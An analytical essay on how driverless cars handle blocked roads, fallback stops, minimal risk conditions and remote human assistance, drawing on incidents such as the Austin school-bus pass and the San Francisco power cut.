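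Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incursions. In May it claimed that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). At that rate, they would have done so about 370,000 times in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, and eight failures would amount to about one in 46,000. But the figure combines freeways with city streets, where most of the driving takes place and a car in difficulty can usually just brake. The failure rate for freeway closures must be higher, but nobody outside the company can calculate it without knowing how many closures its cars encountered.

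The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the 11 incursions were independent, having no collisions among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in nearly one incursion out of four. Clubic points out that an error involving a road worker at around 100 kilometres an hour is almost always fatal. Workers behind a line of cones sometimes have their backs to traffic because they rely on drivers to stay out.

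### Telling the car directly

Road authorities could send closures to driverless cars as data, instead of the cars being taught to interpret every cone and gesture. A record of planned roadworks might list the road, the lanes, and the start and end times. The operator adds the record to the map, and the route planner avoids the closed section before the car detects any cones. This suits cases like the six in Phoenix, where the roadworks had been planned. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify such zones better.

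Under California law (Assembly Bill 1777) and the state DMV's April rules, local emergency officials can electronically send robotaxi companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Driverless cars may not enter the zone during the incident, and any already inside must leave. The company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet out. If its cars violate the zone, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

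The law also lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV. An earlier version would have let them issue tickets, but legislators weakened it late in the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025).

A zone removes most of the difficulty in the 8 May collision. The car has no gesture to interpret, the company can verify who sent the message, and the boundary is a line on a map. The order stays in force until an official withdraws it, regardless of which vehicles pass in front of the car's camera. It also reaches every car at once, so cars don't have to detect the closure individually.

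But somebody has to create the zone first. An officer who has just pulled a patrol car across a lane is busy with traffic, and may have to radio a colleague who can send the message. The company's two minutes start only when the message is sent. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 3.5 kilometres in that time, so it could be well short of the scene when the message goes out and past it before the company has to act.

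Some closures are also hard to draw as zones. A traffic break, for example, moves along the freeway with the police car. If only one lane is closed, the zone and the car's estimate of its position must be accurate to within a metre or two, or the car will avoid the wrong lane. Officials could instead close the whole road to driverless cars, but this would divert those cars from lanes that are open to everyone else. They can use a zone to keep cars away from a junction, but not to tell the car at the front of the queue when to go.

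Planned closures also change. A crew may start late, finish early or put its cones in a different lane from the one recorded. The car makes an unnecessary detour if the record wrongly shows a lane as closed, but it may drive towards people working in the lane if the record wrongly shows it as open. An operator can therefore use the data to keep cars out of a road, but not to confirm that the road is open. The car still needs to recognise cones and officers, and it will have less practice at recognising them if the data keeps it away from most closures.

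In late 2025 a Waymo drove through a police standoff in downtown Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. California's emergency zones were not yet available. Even if they had been, a car that arrived before an official sent the emergency-zone message would have had to rely only on what it could detect at the scene.

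## Stopping as the fallback

A driverless car that can neither pass the bin nor turn back has to stop behind it. A car with a failing sensor, or one caught in a sudden downpour, usually has more options. It can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive on to somewhere better, such as a car park.

### Where to stop

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a paper from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, sorts these stops into two categories. In a "park vehicle" stop, the car leaves the driving lane and parks, while in a "stop-in-path" it makes a controlled stop in its own lane. The group prefers parking whenever the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect what is around it. With enough backup equipment, the car may finish the trip, perhaps more slowly. Stopping in the lane is for cases such as a broken axle, or a power failure in stop-and-go traffic,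 when the reserve battery may run out before the car can reach the roadside.

Leaving the lane takes more driving, often with the fault that made the stop necessary. Let m be the chance of a collision during the move, r the chance of a collision per minute once the car has stopped, and t the number of minutes until the car can leave or somebody removes it. As long as these chances are small,

total risk ≈ m + r × t.

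Suppose a car with a damaged sensor can either stop where it is, at a risk of 10 in a million per minute, or crawl 200 metres to a hard shoulder. The crawl carries a risk of 100 in a million, and waiting on the shoulder adds only 1 in a million per minute.

| | Total risk if help takes 2 minutes | Total risk if help takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 20 in a million | 300 in a million |
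| Crawl to the shoulder | 102 in a million | 130 in a million |

With these invented figures, the crawl is worth the risk if help takes more than about 11 minutes. The software therefore can't choose the best place to stop without an estimate of how long the car will be there. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, cite earlier research that similarly assesses stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves them.

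Pulling over can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it. Tandon and colleagues cite this as a case where a sudden stop caused more harm, but the dragging happened because the car moved again after stopping.

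Even a car that pulls over successfully may obstruct traffic. Tandon and colleagues also describe how several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution during a storm in Austin. The cars partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and the police had to intervene.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE International's 2021 definition of a minimal risk condition requires a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Its 2018 definition, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium quotes, referred only to "a condition" and did not require the vehicle to be stopped.

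Neither definition limits how much risk may remain, and the consortium notes that the 2018 definition gives no criteria for deciding whether a particular stop is acceptable. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk available, which may still be high. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway can be in a minimal risk condition if every alternative was riskier.

SAE International distinguishes reaching a minimal risk condition from a failure mitigation strategy, which stops the vehicle when the automated driving system no longer can. If an axle breaks, the system can still detect its surroundings and make a controlled stop, so the car reaches a minimal risk condition. If a swarm of insects covers several sensors at once, or the backup power fails after the main supply, the system is incapacitated. The vehicle then brakes because continuing without a working system would be worse. A bystander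 might see no difference, since both cars could be stopped in the same lane.

The consortium lists a blocked road with no usable shoulder as one reason for a car to stop in its lane. It counts such a blockage as outside the car's operational design domain, and recommends that the car wait until someone clears the obstruction or the fleet operator deals with it. Kröger and Brettin, by contrast, list "objects on the roadway" among the problems a car can meet inside its domain. On either view, a car that stops behind the bin has reached a minimal risk condition, even if it stays there for an hour with a queue behind it.

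### Smith's case for a floor

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, thinks the definition sets too low a standard. His proposal for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society distinguishes two kinds of minimal risk condition. The "attainable" one is what a car can reach given the limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The "expected" one is what it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, so a weakness in the automated driving system doesn't excuse a worse stop.

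Smith uses the second term to require that the car at least stop outside an active travel lane, unless the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle prevent it. He gives three examples in which the best a level 4 car can do is stop in its lane.

| What happens | What Smith expects | Has the automated driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | A stop in the lane | No |
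| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable for everyone | A stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | A stop on the shoulder | Yes |

In the third case, the shoulder is free and the vehicle could still drive to it, but the system can't detect whether the way there is clear. Smith wants people to call this a failure, though he doesn't necessarily blame the developer, since every system fails sometimes.

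His main argument is that the levels of automation don't make sense without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition that a level 4 system must reach. If that condition is whatever stop the system can manage, then every system that reliably stops is at level 4, and nothing remains at level 3. A typical level 3 feature does stop the car if the driver fails to take over, but it doesn't consistently move it to the shoulder. Without a minimum, a developer could also lower the standard for its own car by leaving out a backup power supply.

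Smith admits that the boundary between the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. But SAE International already relies on this boundary when it defines failure mitigation as a function of the vehicle.

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, prompted by the San Francisco power cut, offers a simpler test. A car waiting for remote assistance is arguably at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not". A robotaxi passes this test if it waits behind the bin for a gap in oncoming traffic, but fails if it is still there after the other lane has been clear for five minutes.

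The test is less clear if bins block both lanes. A human driver would get out and move one, but that isn't part of the driving task, so the automated driving system would have done nothing wrong. Smith's floor can show that a system drives badly, but it doesn't cover whether the service has anyone to clear the road.

Smith wrote that he had been pushing for a minimum requirement for four years, and that the term might "unfortunately" soon become "mitigated risk condition". That wording could require even less of a car, because a risk can be mitigated and still be far above the lowest available. As of September 2026, no new edition had made the change. The international version of the 2021 text from SAE International and ISO was still current, but it was under review and a revision was in preparation.

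### The fire engine in San Francisco

That minimum would not have helped the San Francisco fire crew that met a Cruise car while trying to pass a garbage truck in April 2022. At about 4 a.m., the empty car was approaching in the oncoming lane, the crew's only way past. It detected the fire engine, pulled to the right, stopped and called for remote assistance, as its developers had intended, according to Highways News' *Driverless car got in fire engine's way in San Francisco*.

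Parked cars kept the Cruise car from pulling over far enough to let the fire engine through. It could make room only by reversing into the junction right behind it, which Cruise generally programmed its cars not to do. Cruise declined to say whether the car could eventually have done so, either by itself or if a remote assistant told it to. The garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck, and the fire engine got going about 25 seconds after it had met the car.

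A Cruise spokeswoman said the car had "correctly yielded", according to Newshub's *Driverless vehicle in the US blocks fire truck responding to emergency*. The city told the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, that the incident had slowed the response to a fire that caused property damage and injuries. Highways News wrote that the fire department was probably overstating the incident's seriousness, since a 25-second delay is not unusual and the garbage truck was the main cause.

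That is fair about the delay itself, and the passage Newshub quotes from the city's filing doesn't attribute any injury to those 25 seconds. But the delay was short because the garbage truck's driver acted quickly. Without that driver, the crew would have had to wait for a remote assistant to respond and find a manoeuvre the car could carry out, and the car might not have been able to reverse.

Pulling to the right and stopping works when an emergency vehicle needs the middle of the road, but here the fire engine needed the lane where the car had stopped. To detect this, the car would have had to infer where the fire engine was trying to go, as Brooks does when he works out what a stopped truck is there to do. The fire department seemed to think a human driver could have backed out of the way.

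The car had also met Smith's standard, since it stopped in an active lane only because parked cars prevented it from leaving. But a rule about where a car should stop doesn't require it to move again when somebody needs the space.

### Stopped on the tracks

On Monday 16 November 2026, a Waymo was on the tram tracks at the County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego when the crossing gates came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing the local television station CBS 8, reports that a station guard said two passengers got out when they saw the gates falling. The empty car then reversed through a lowered gate, breaking the gate's arm and its own rear window but injuring nobody.

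A train was approaching, and the car had apparently made a wrong turn, according to Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck*. The city's transit agency began an investigation, and Waymo did not respond to questions about the incident, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). So it is unclear whether the car's software initiated the reversal or a remote assistant suggested it.

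Once the car was on the tracks, reversing through the gate was much better than staying there. A planner that ranked "do not hit anything", even a gate, above every other rule would have left the car in front of the train. The formula for choosing a stopping place also needs adjusting, because it assumes that every minute is equally dangerous. On a railway, the risk is close to zero until a train comes, then very high within seconds.

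On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Texas stopped past the crossing arm but short of the tracks while a train went by. Waymo said the warning lights had only just started to flash, and that braking hard enough to stop before the arm might have caused a rear-end collision, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. The car stopped more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, which Waymo considered safe. The company also said its cars had handled more than 300 similar crossings without trouble, but that is a small number when a single mistake could put a car in front of a train.

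After the Texas case, Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing. Kröger and Brettin propose a general version of this precaution. If the car might have to stop where stopping would be unacceptably dangerous, the developer should exclude that place from the operational design domain, even if the car can normally drive there. This would rule out some level crossings and narrow bridges, but it wouldn't protect a car that took a wrong turn onto the tracks.

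### What the published incidents show

Tandon and colleagues compiled a table of 11 entries from news reports, public hearings and official filings, and assigned each to the stage or stages of the driving software that seemed to be at fault. They attributed seven entries at least partly to control, six to planning and five to perception, with most entries involving two stages.

One entry describes about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and couldn't move, blocking travel lanes in a neighbourhood with narrow streets. Another describes a robotaxi that obstructed an ambulance crew in Austin. These stops may have seemed safe when the software assessed one vehicle at a time, but they caused problems for both cars and people.

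The table can't show how often these incidents happen. Five entries come from a single 2024 hearing in the California State Assembly, and one concerns a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. Some entries cover repeated events, such as robotaxis making unplanned stops in front of buses and trams, while others cover a single event. Several are not mainly about stopping, including one about a car that drove away from police officers.

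Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They still say they aimed for a representative sample of the problems cars have in dealing with people. But journalists and witnesses at hearings tend to pick out serious or strange cases, so the sample is unlikely to include a car that blocks a side street for ten minutes. Assigning incidents to software stages is also uncertain, because an outsider who knows only that a car stopped in the wrong place can't tell whether the software misread the scene or chose the wrong response.

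### Leaving the stopped state

The Cruise car in front of the fire engine needed to move again within seconds. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards deal mainly with how a car reaches a minimal risk condition and give few details about how it should leave one. Their preprint lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and an occupant interfering with the controls.

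For five of these reasons, they drew up "scenario trees". A tree starts with one cause, such as a power failure, and branches at yes-or-no questions about what still works and what the remote operator can do. Each path ends in a different outcome. In most of the cases they examined, the car could stop safely, but in some it would have carried on driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many paths ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with part of its system still defective.

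The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees show what could happen but not how likely it is. Kröger and Brettin also restricted the study to privately used cars. They note that a fleet brings extra problems, such as a road shoulder too small for several stopped vehicles.

Their examples do show why restarting is difficult. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane, and the remote operator wants to move it to the shoulder. The connection could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to steering round the stationary car may also be surprised when it moves. The operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and taking an unacceptable risk by moving it.

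Under the EU's regulation, a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition only after the system, an onboard or remote operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, is stricter and always requires human interaction before the car resumes. Neither gives detailed steps for rejoining traffic, according to Kröger and Brettin, and the EU leaves the operating procedure to the manufacturer's manual.

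If a bin in the road counts as the cause of a stop, a literal reading of the EU rule keeps the car there until somebody moves the bin, even if the other lane is empty. A regulator could avoid this by defining the cause as the lack of a safe way past, so that the car could leave once oncoming traffic had cleared. The rule suits a failed sensor better, because driving away doesn't repair the sensor.

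In June 2026, regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). A mandatory Chinese standard for level 3 and level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027 and includes requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimum-risk strategy, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

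### Delay in exchange for fewer crashes

The main defence of stopping is that it reduces crashes, even though it causes delay. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and its software or a remote assistant has time to work out what is happening. On city streets, other traffic is slow enough for most drivers to see the car and avoid it. If a company made its cars less likely to stop, they would block fewer streets but would probably also cause some collisions.

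Waymo can point to its crash record in support of this. Using its own data, the company claims a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the cities where it operates, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. The figure may not cover all of the 127 million driverless miles the company has claimed. This comparison is fairer than one with national averages, but the average driver is a lower standard than Britain's "careful and competent" one.

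Empty cars also complicate the comparison. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an opinion piece, the public transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) writes that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months were without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so robotaxis would have fewer crashes with injuries even if they crashed as often as human drivers. This may explain part of the 94% reduction, but it can't explain all of it, because many of the people hurt in crashes are outside the car or in another vehicle.

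The figure also doesn't show how much safety comes from stopping. Waymo's cars would avoid many of the crashes that people cause by drinking, texting or falling asleep, even if the cars never stopped behind a bin. To defend a particular kind of stop, the company would need to show that cars which make it crash less than similar cars which don't, because a company could use its overall record to excuse any blocked street.

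Blocking a street does harm that crash statistics don't record. In Phoenix in January 2026, a Waymo got stuck on light-rail tracks and its passenger fled. Northbound and southbound trains had to exchange passengers and turn back, according to MotorBiscuit. Clearing the car from the tracks took up to 15 minutes. Nothing hit the car, so crash statistics don't include the incident. They also wouldn't include the death of a patient who died because a robotaxi had delayed an ambulance.

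The delay to other traffic grows faster than the length of the stoppage. If q vehicles arrive per minute and none can get past or turn off, a stoppage of t minutes holds up q × t vehicles for an average of t/2 minutes each, so

total delay = q × t² / 2.

On a road carrying 300 vehicles an hour, or five a minute, a ten-minute stoppage delays other drivers by a total of 250 minutes. A half-hour stoppage delays them by 2,250 minutes, nine times as much. The real total is higher because the queue takes time to clear after the car has gone.

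The same sums allow a rough comparison between the delays and the safety benefit. In the earlier example, 4,000 robotaxis drove 800,000 miles a day and 80 of them got stuck. If each blocks such a street for ten minutes, other drivers lose about 333 hours a day. Suppose human drivers would have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, and the robotaxis have 94% fewer. The fleet then prevents about one such crash a week, with roughly 2,200 hours of delay for each one prevented. Many people would accept that, even if stopping helped prevent only some of those crashes.

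But the total gives a minute of a commuter's time the same weight as a minute of an ambulance crew's. The average also hides nights like the Fourth of July in San Francisco, when some Waymos stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear. A car with a dead battery can't move even if the road ahead clears.

Real figures would be better than these invented ones. California requires Waymo to report its stoppages to the Public Utilities Commission, but according to Hatlestad, the company has redacted the locations and durations of stops away from the kerb as confidential. The public therefore can't calculate how much delay the cars cause or find out whether they tend to stop on the routes that ambulances use. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who used to champion the company, is pressing the state for more transparency.

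## Help from a remote human

A driverless car stuck behind the bin can send a request for help to a remote human. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to find out how this works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries. Waymo, Tesla, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also replied. The letters describe remote assistance in unusual detail, though each company had an interest in making its human helpers sound unimportant.

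### One request, step by step

A Waymo requests help when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful. According to Waymo's letter, it may do so as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. Nobody watches the car before the request, which goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.

The agent then looks at the scene through the car's sensors. Zoox gives its staff access to the car's visual and audio data and its planned actions. Motional's agents get data from the outside cameras and sensors but none from the cabin. In the bin example, an agent would see the bin, the centre line and part of the oncoming lane, but couldn't lean out of the window for a better look.

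Some requests are questions, such as whether a bin is blocking the lane, and the agent picks an answer. In others, the car sends a plan, and the agent approves it or suggests a different path. In Motional's example, an agent suggests two lane changes in a row to get a car round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres that the company has not cleared in advance, which could include crossing a solid line to pass a bin.

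The car checks the suggested path against its own sensors before following it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a case in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the remote agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

The robotaxi has to make this check because the agent's information goes out of date. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. An oncoming car at 30 miles an hour travels 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250. The agent's thinking time matters far more. If the agent takes 10 seconds to answer, the same car travels 134 metres. The agent can tell the robotaxi that the object is a bin and that crossing the line is acceptable, because both will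 still be true in a minute, but the robotaxi has to find the gap in the traffic itself.

Waymo says its remote agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe even if no answer comes, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's and Nuro's cars go to a safe state if they lose the connection, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. These fallbacks don't get a car past an obstacle, so a car without an answer stays where it is in a narrow street with nowhere to pull over.

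### What the agents may do

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing.

The table compares Waymo with three of the other companies.

| | Waymo | Aurora | May Mobility | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
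| What agents can do | Answer questions, suggest paths | Give information and advice | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve the car's own | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards |
| Can they drive the vehicle? | No, but a 2 mph tool exists | No | No | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Texas, Pennsylvania | Michigan | Texas, California |
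| Typical one-way latency | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not disclosed | 100–140 ms | Not disclosed |

Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a car that has stopped on a fast road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. Moving 10 metres this way takes about 11 seconds, and traffic at 65 mph covers more than 300 metres in that time. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. It also says it doesn't use remote driving, though an agent who sets a car moving at a chosen angle comes close to it.

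Tesla openly allows its agents to drive a car remotely as a last resort. The agent takes over when the car is stationary or nearly so. Tesla says this lets the agent move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it. If the software did not steer the car round the bin, a Tesla agent could.

The speed limit makes sense because latency is much more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the investigation report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If the picture and the agent's command each take 150 milliseconds to arrive, a car going 30 miles an hour travels 4 metres between sending the picture and receiving the command, even if the agent reacts instantly. At 10 miles an hour, the distance is 1.3 metres.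 The report found no research or federal standard that sets a safe latency for remote assistance.

### Is it really only advice?

The companies say that an agent gives advice and the software drives, except when a Tesla agent takes over. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states this position in its title. The claim is reasonable for some mistakes. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the car can detect the van and reject the path. In 2025, auditors from the testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's practice matched an industry group's guidance on remote assistance, but a practice can meet the definition of remote assistance and still produce bad advice.

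Koopman rejects the idea that remote agents have no role in safety because they have no steering wheel. The tasks he says they might perform include deciding when a car may enter the opposing lane to get round an obstruction, which is the decision needed when a bin blocks the lane. If an agent approves this just before a blind bend and the car hits an oncoming motorcyclist, the approval helped to cause the crash, regardless of who was steering.

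The disagreement is about how much of the agent's answer the car can check. The car can compare a suggested path with the objects its sensors detect. But if it asked because its software was unsure of the answer, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. Koopman writes that in January 2024 a Waymo drove through a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, though there were no reports of injuries. A check for collisions doesn't necessarily catch this kind of mistake, because the road ahead may be empty at a red light.

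Koopman's list also includes deciding whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, it sent a crash alert to its remote centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. A Waymo that hit a student in Santa Monica, California, stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the student walked to the kerb. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries. An agent who gave such directions while somebody was still under the car could cause very serious harm, even if the directions counted only as advice.

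Koopman wants the law to hold the manufacturer responsible when its software accepts bad advice. If the software can't handle a situation, he thinks it should hand full control to a qualified human driver. He advises against blaming the agents, who may have only a few seconds to understand a scene they can't see properly. German law at least identifies who decides, by requiring a human technical supervisor to approve any manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule.

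He also wants every agent to be licensed to drive the type of vehicle they assist and to work where they can be held legally accountable. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses agents abroad, and it requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Koopman worries that an agent under time pressure will simply press "proceed". Waymo times its agents, but it also checks their accuracy and immediately withdraws certification from any who make a mistake.

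### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, then drove past it because of a remote agent's answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

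The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four human drivers passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. One more human driver followed it, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. But the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's policy on foreign licences doesn't explain the mistake. A short delay probably doesn't explain it either, since the signals were on when the car stopped and the arms were still out when it left. The NTSB has not determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

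Markey's office also asks why the car followed the advice, which seems the better question. Suppose the software had put the chance that the signals were on at 70%. Suppose also that agents give the wrong answer once in 50 times, whether the signals are on or off. After one "No", the chance that they are on is

0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98), or about 4.5%.

If passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should wait whenever the chance that the signals are active is above about 0.1%, as with the bags in the road. After one agent's "No", the chance is still above that, so a car that treated the answer as evidence would stay put and ask a second agent. Another "No" would bring the chance just below 0.1%, but only if the agents' errors were independent. A poor camera image that misled the first agent could easily mislead the second.

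By then Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. Before the company's recall in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB later began looking into another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January also show that involving a person doesn't guarantee the right decision.

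### Two cars in a narrow street

Finding a way out of a blocked street is usually harder than answering a single yes-or-no question, as the agent in the school bus case had to do. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* (2025), a case study from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and a company called Automated Mobility Services, examines an incident involving two Cruise cars in Austin in June 2023. Cruise had programmed routes that kept its cars off the major roads. On one narrow street, illegally parked cars blocked the way, causing a significant traffic delay. The case study concludes that Cruise's remote staff resolved the incident reasonably well, given the circumstances and the difficulty of getting round the blockage.

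Suppose the parked cars leave a gap of 2.3 metres and the robotaxi is 2 metres wide, so it has 15 centimetres to spare on each side. The remote agent has the difficult task of deciding from a screen whether to send it through. The car's lidar can measure the gap better than the agent can. The agent may be better at guessing whether the people who parked there are about to come back, but the picture may give no clue.

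If the gap is too small, the car has to reverse. But if a second robotaxi has pulled up behind it, that one must reverse first, and a van behind that may block them both. If two agents each handle one car, neither may realise that the order matters. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of San Francisco's power cut, and he points out that freeing them can be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

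In a case like this, the driverless car may stay stuck for some time even if the remote agent gives it good advice. The agent can't ask neighbours who owns the blocking car, or move it. Motional says it may send staff to the scene when its agents can't resolve a problem remotely.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that began with a fire at a substation affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left Waymos standing at dark traffic lights. When a car requested confirmation from a remote agent that it could cross a junction, it waited there for the answer.

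Waymo (2026) describes the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of its service the next day.

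The requests came at the same time because the cars ran the same cautious software and the same power cut had darkened the signals in front of them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had kept them as the fleet grew.

Smith considered other explanations before Waymo gave its own. Wireless networks might have failed, which would have kept the cars from receiving advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) did report that the outage knocked out mobile networks. The cars might also have rejected every suggestion, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo blames the volume of requests, which fits the timing, but lost connections could have added to the delays in some places.

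*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the commission how many stoppages had occurred, but it published the number three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, city officials counted at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve.

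The SFCTA mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo also warns that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since the total could include cars that stood in ordinary congestion for two minutes. Still, at least three Waymos obstructed emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others hindered firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

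The same surge that left cars without answers also made it hard for the crews to reach Waymo. The city's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor had to contact Waymo's executives himself.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and said it did not look like a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since the cars could cross dark signals, but the rule that a car should wait at the junction for an answer was also a software design choice. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote help.

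Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there don't need to ask about dark signals, a Waymo manager explained (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In March, Waymo told city supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff better and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not tell them when it would have more capacity to respond.

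### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests it received that evening, so this example is hypothetical. If all 70 agents answer requests about dark signals and each request takes 30 seconds, they clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every two minutes, 500 arrive a minute. At first, the queue grows by 360 requests a minute.

The queue grows more slowly as more cars join it, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach another junction. It levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the agents can clear. If each moving car sends one request every two minutes, 280 cars send the 140 requests a minute that the agents can handle, and the other 720 stand still. Each car waits about five minutes for its answer, drives for two minutes, and stops again at the next dark signal.

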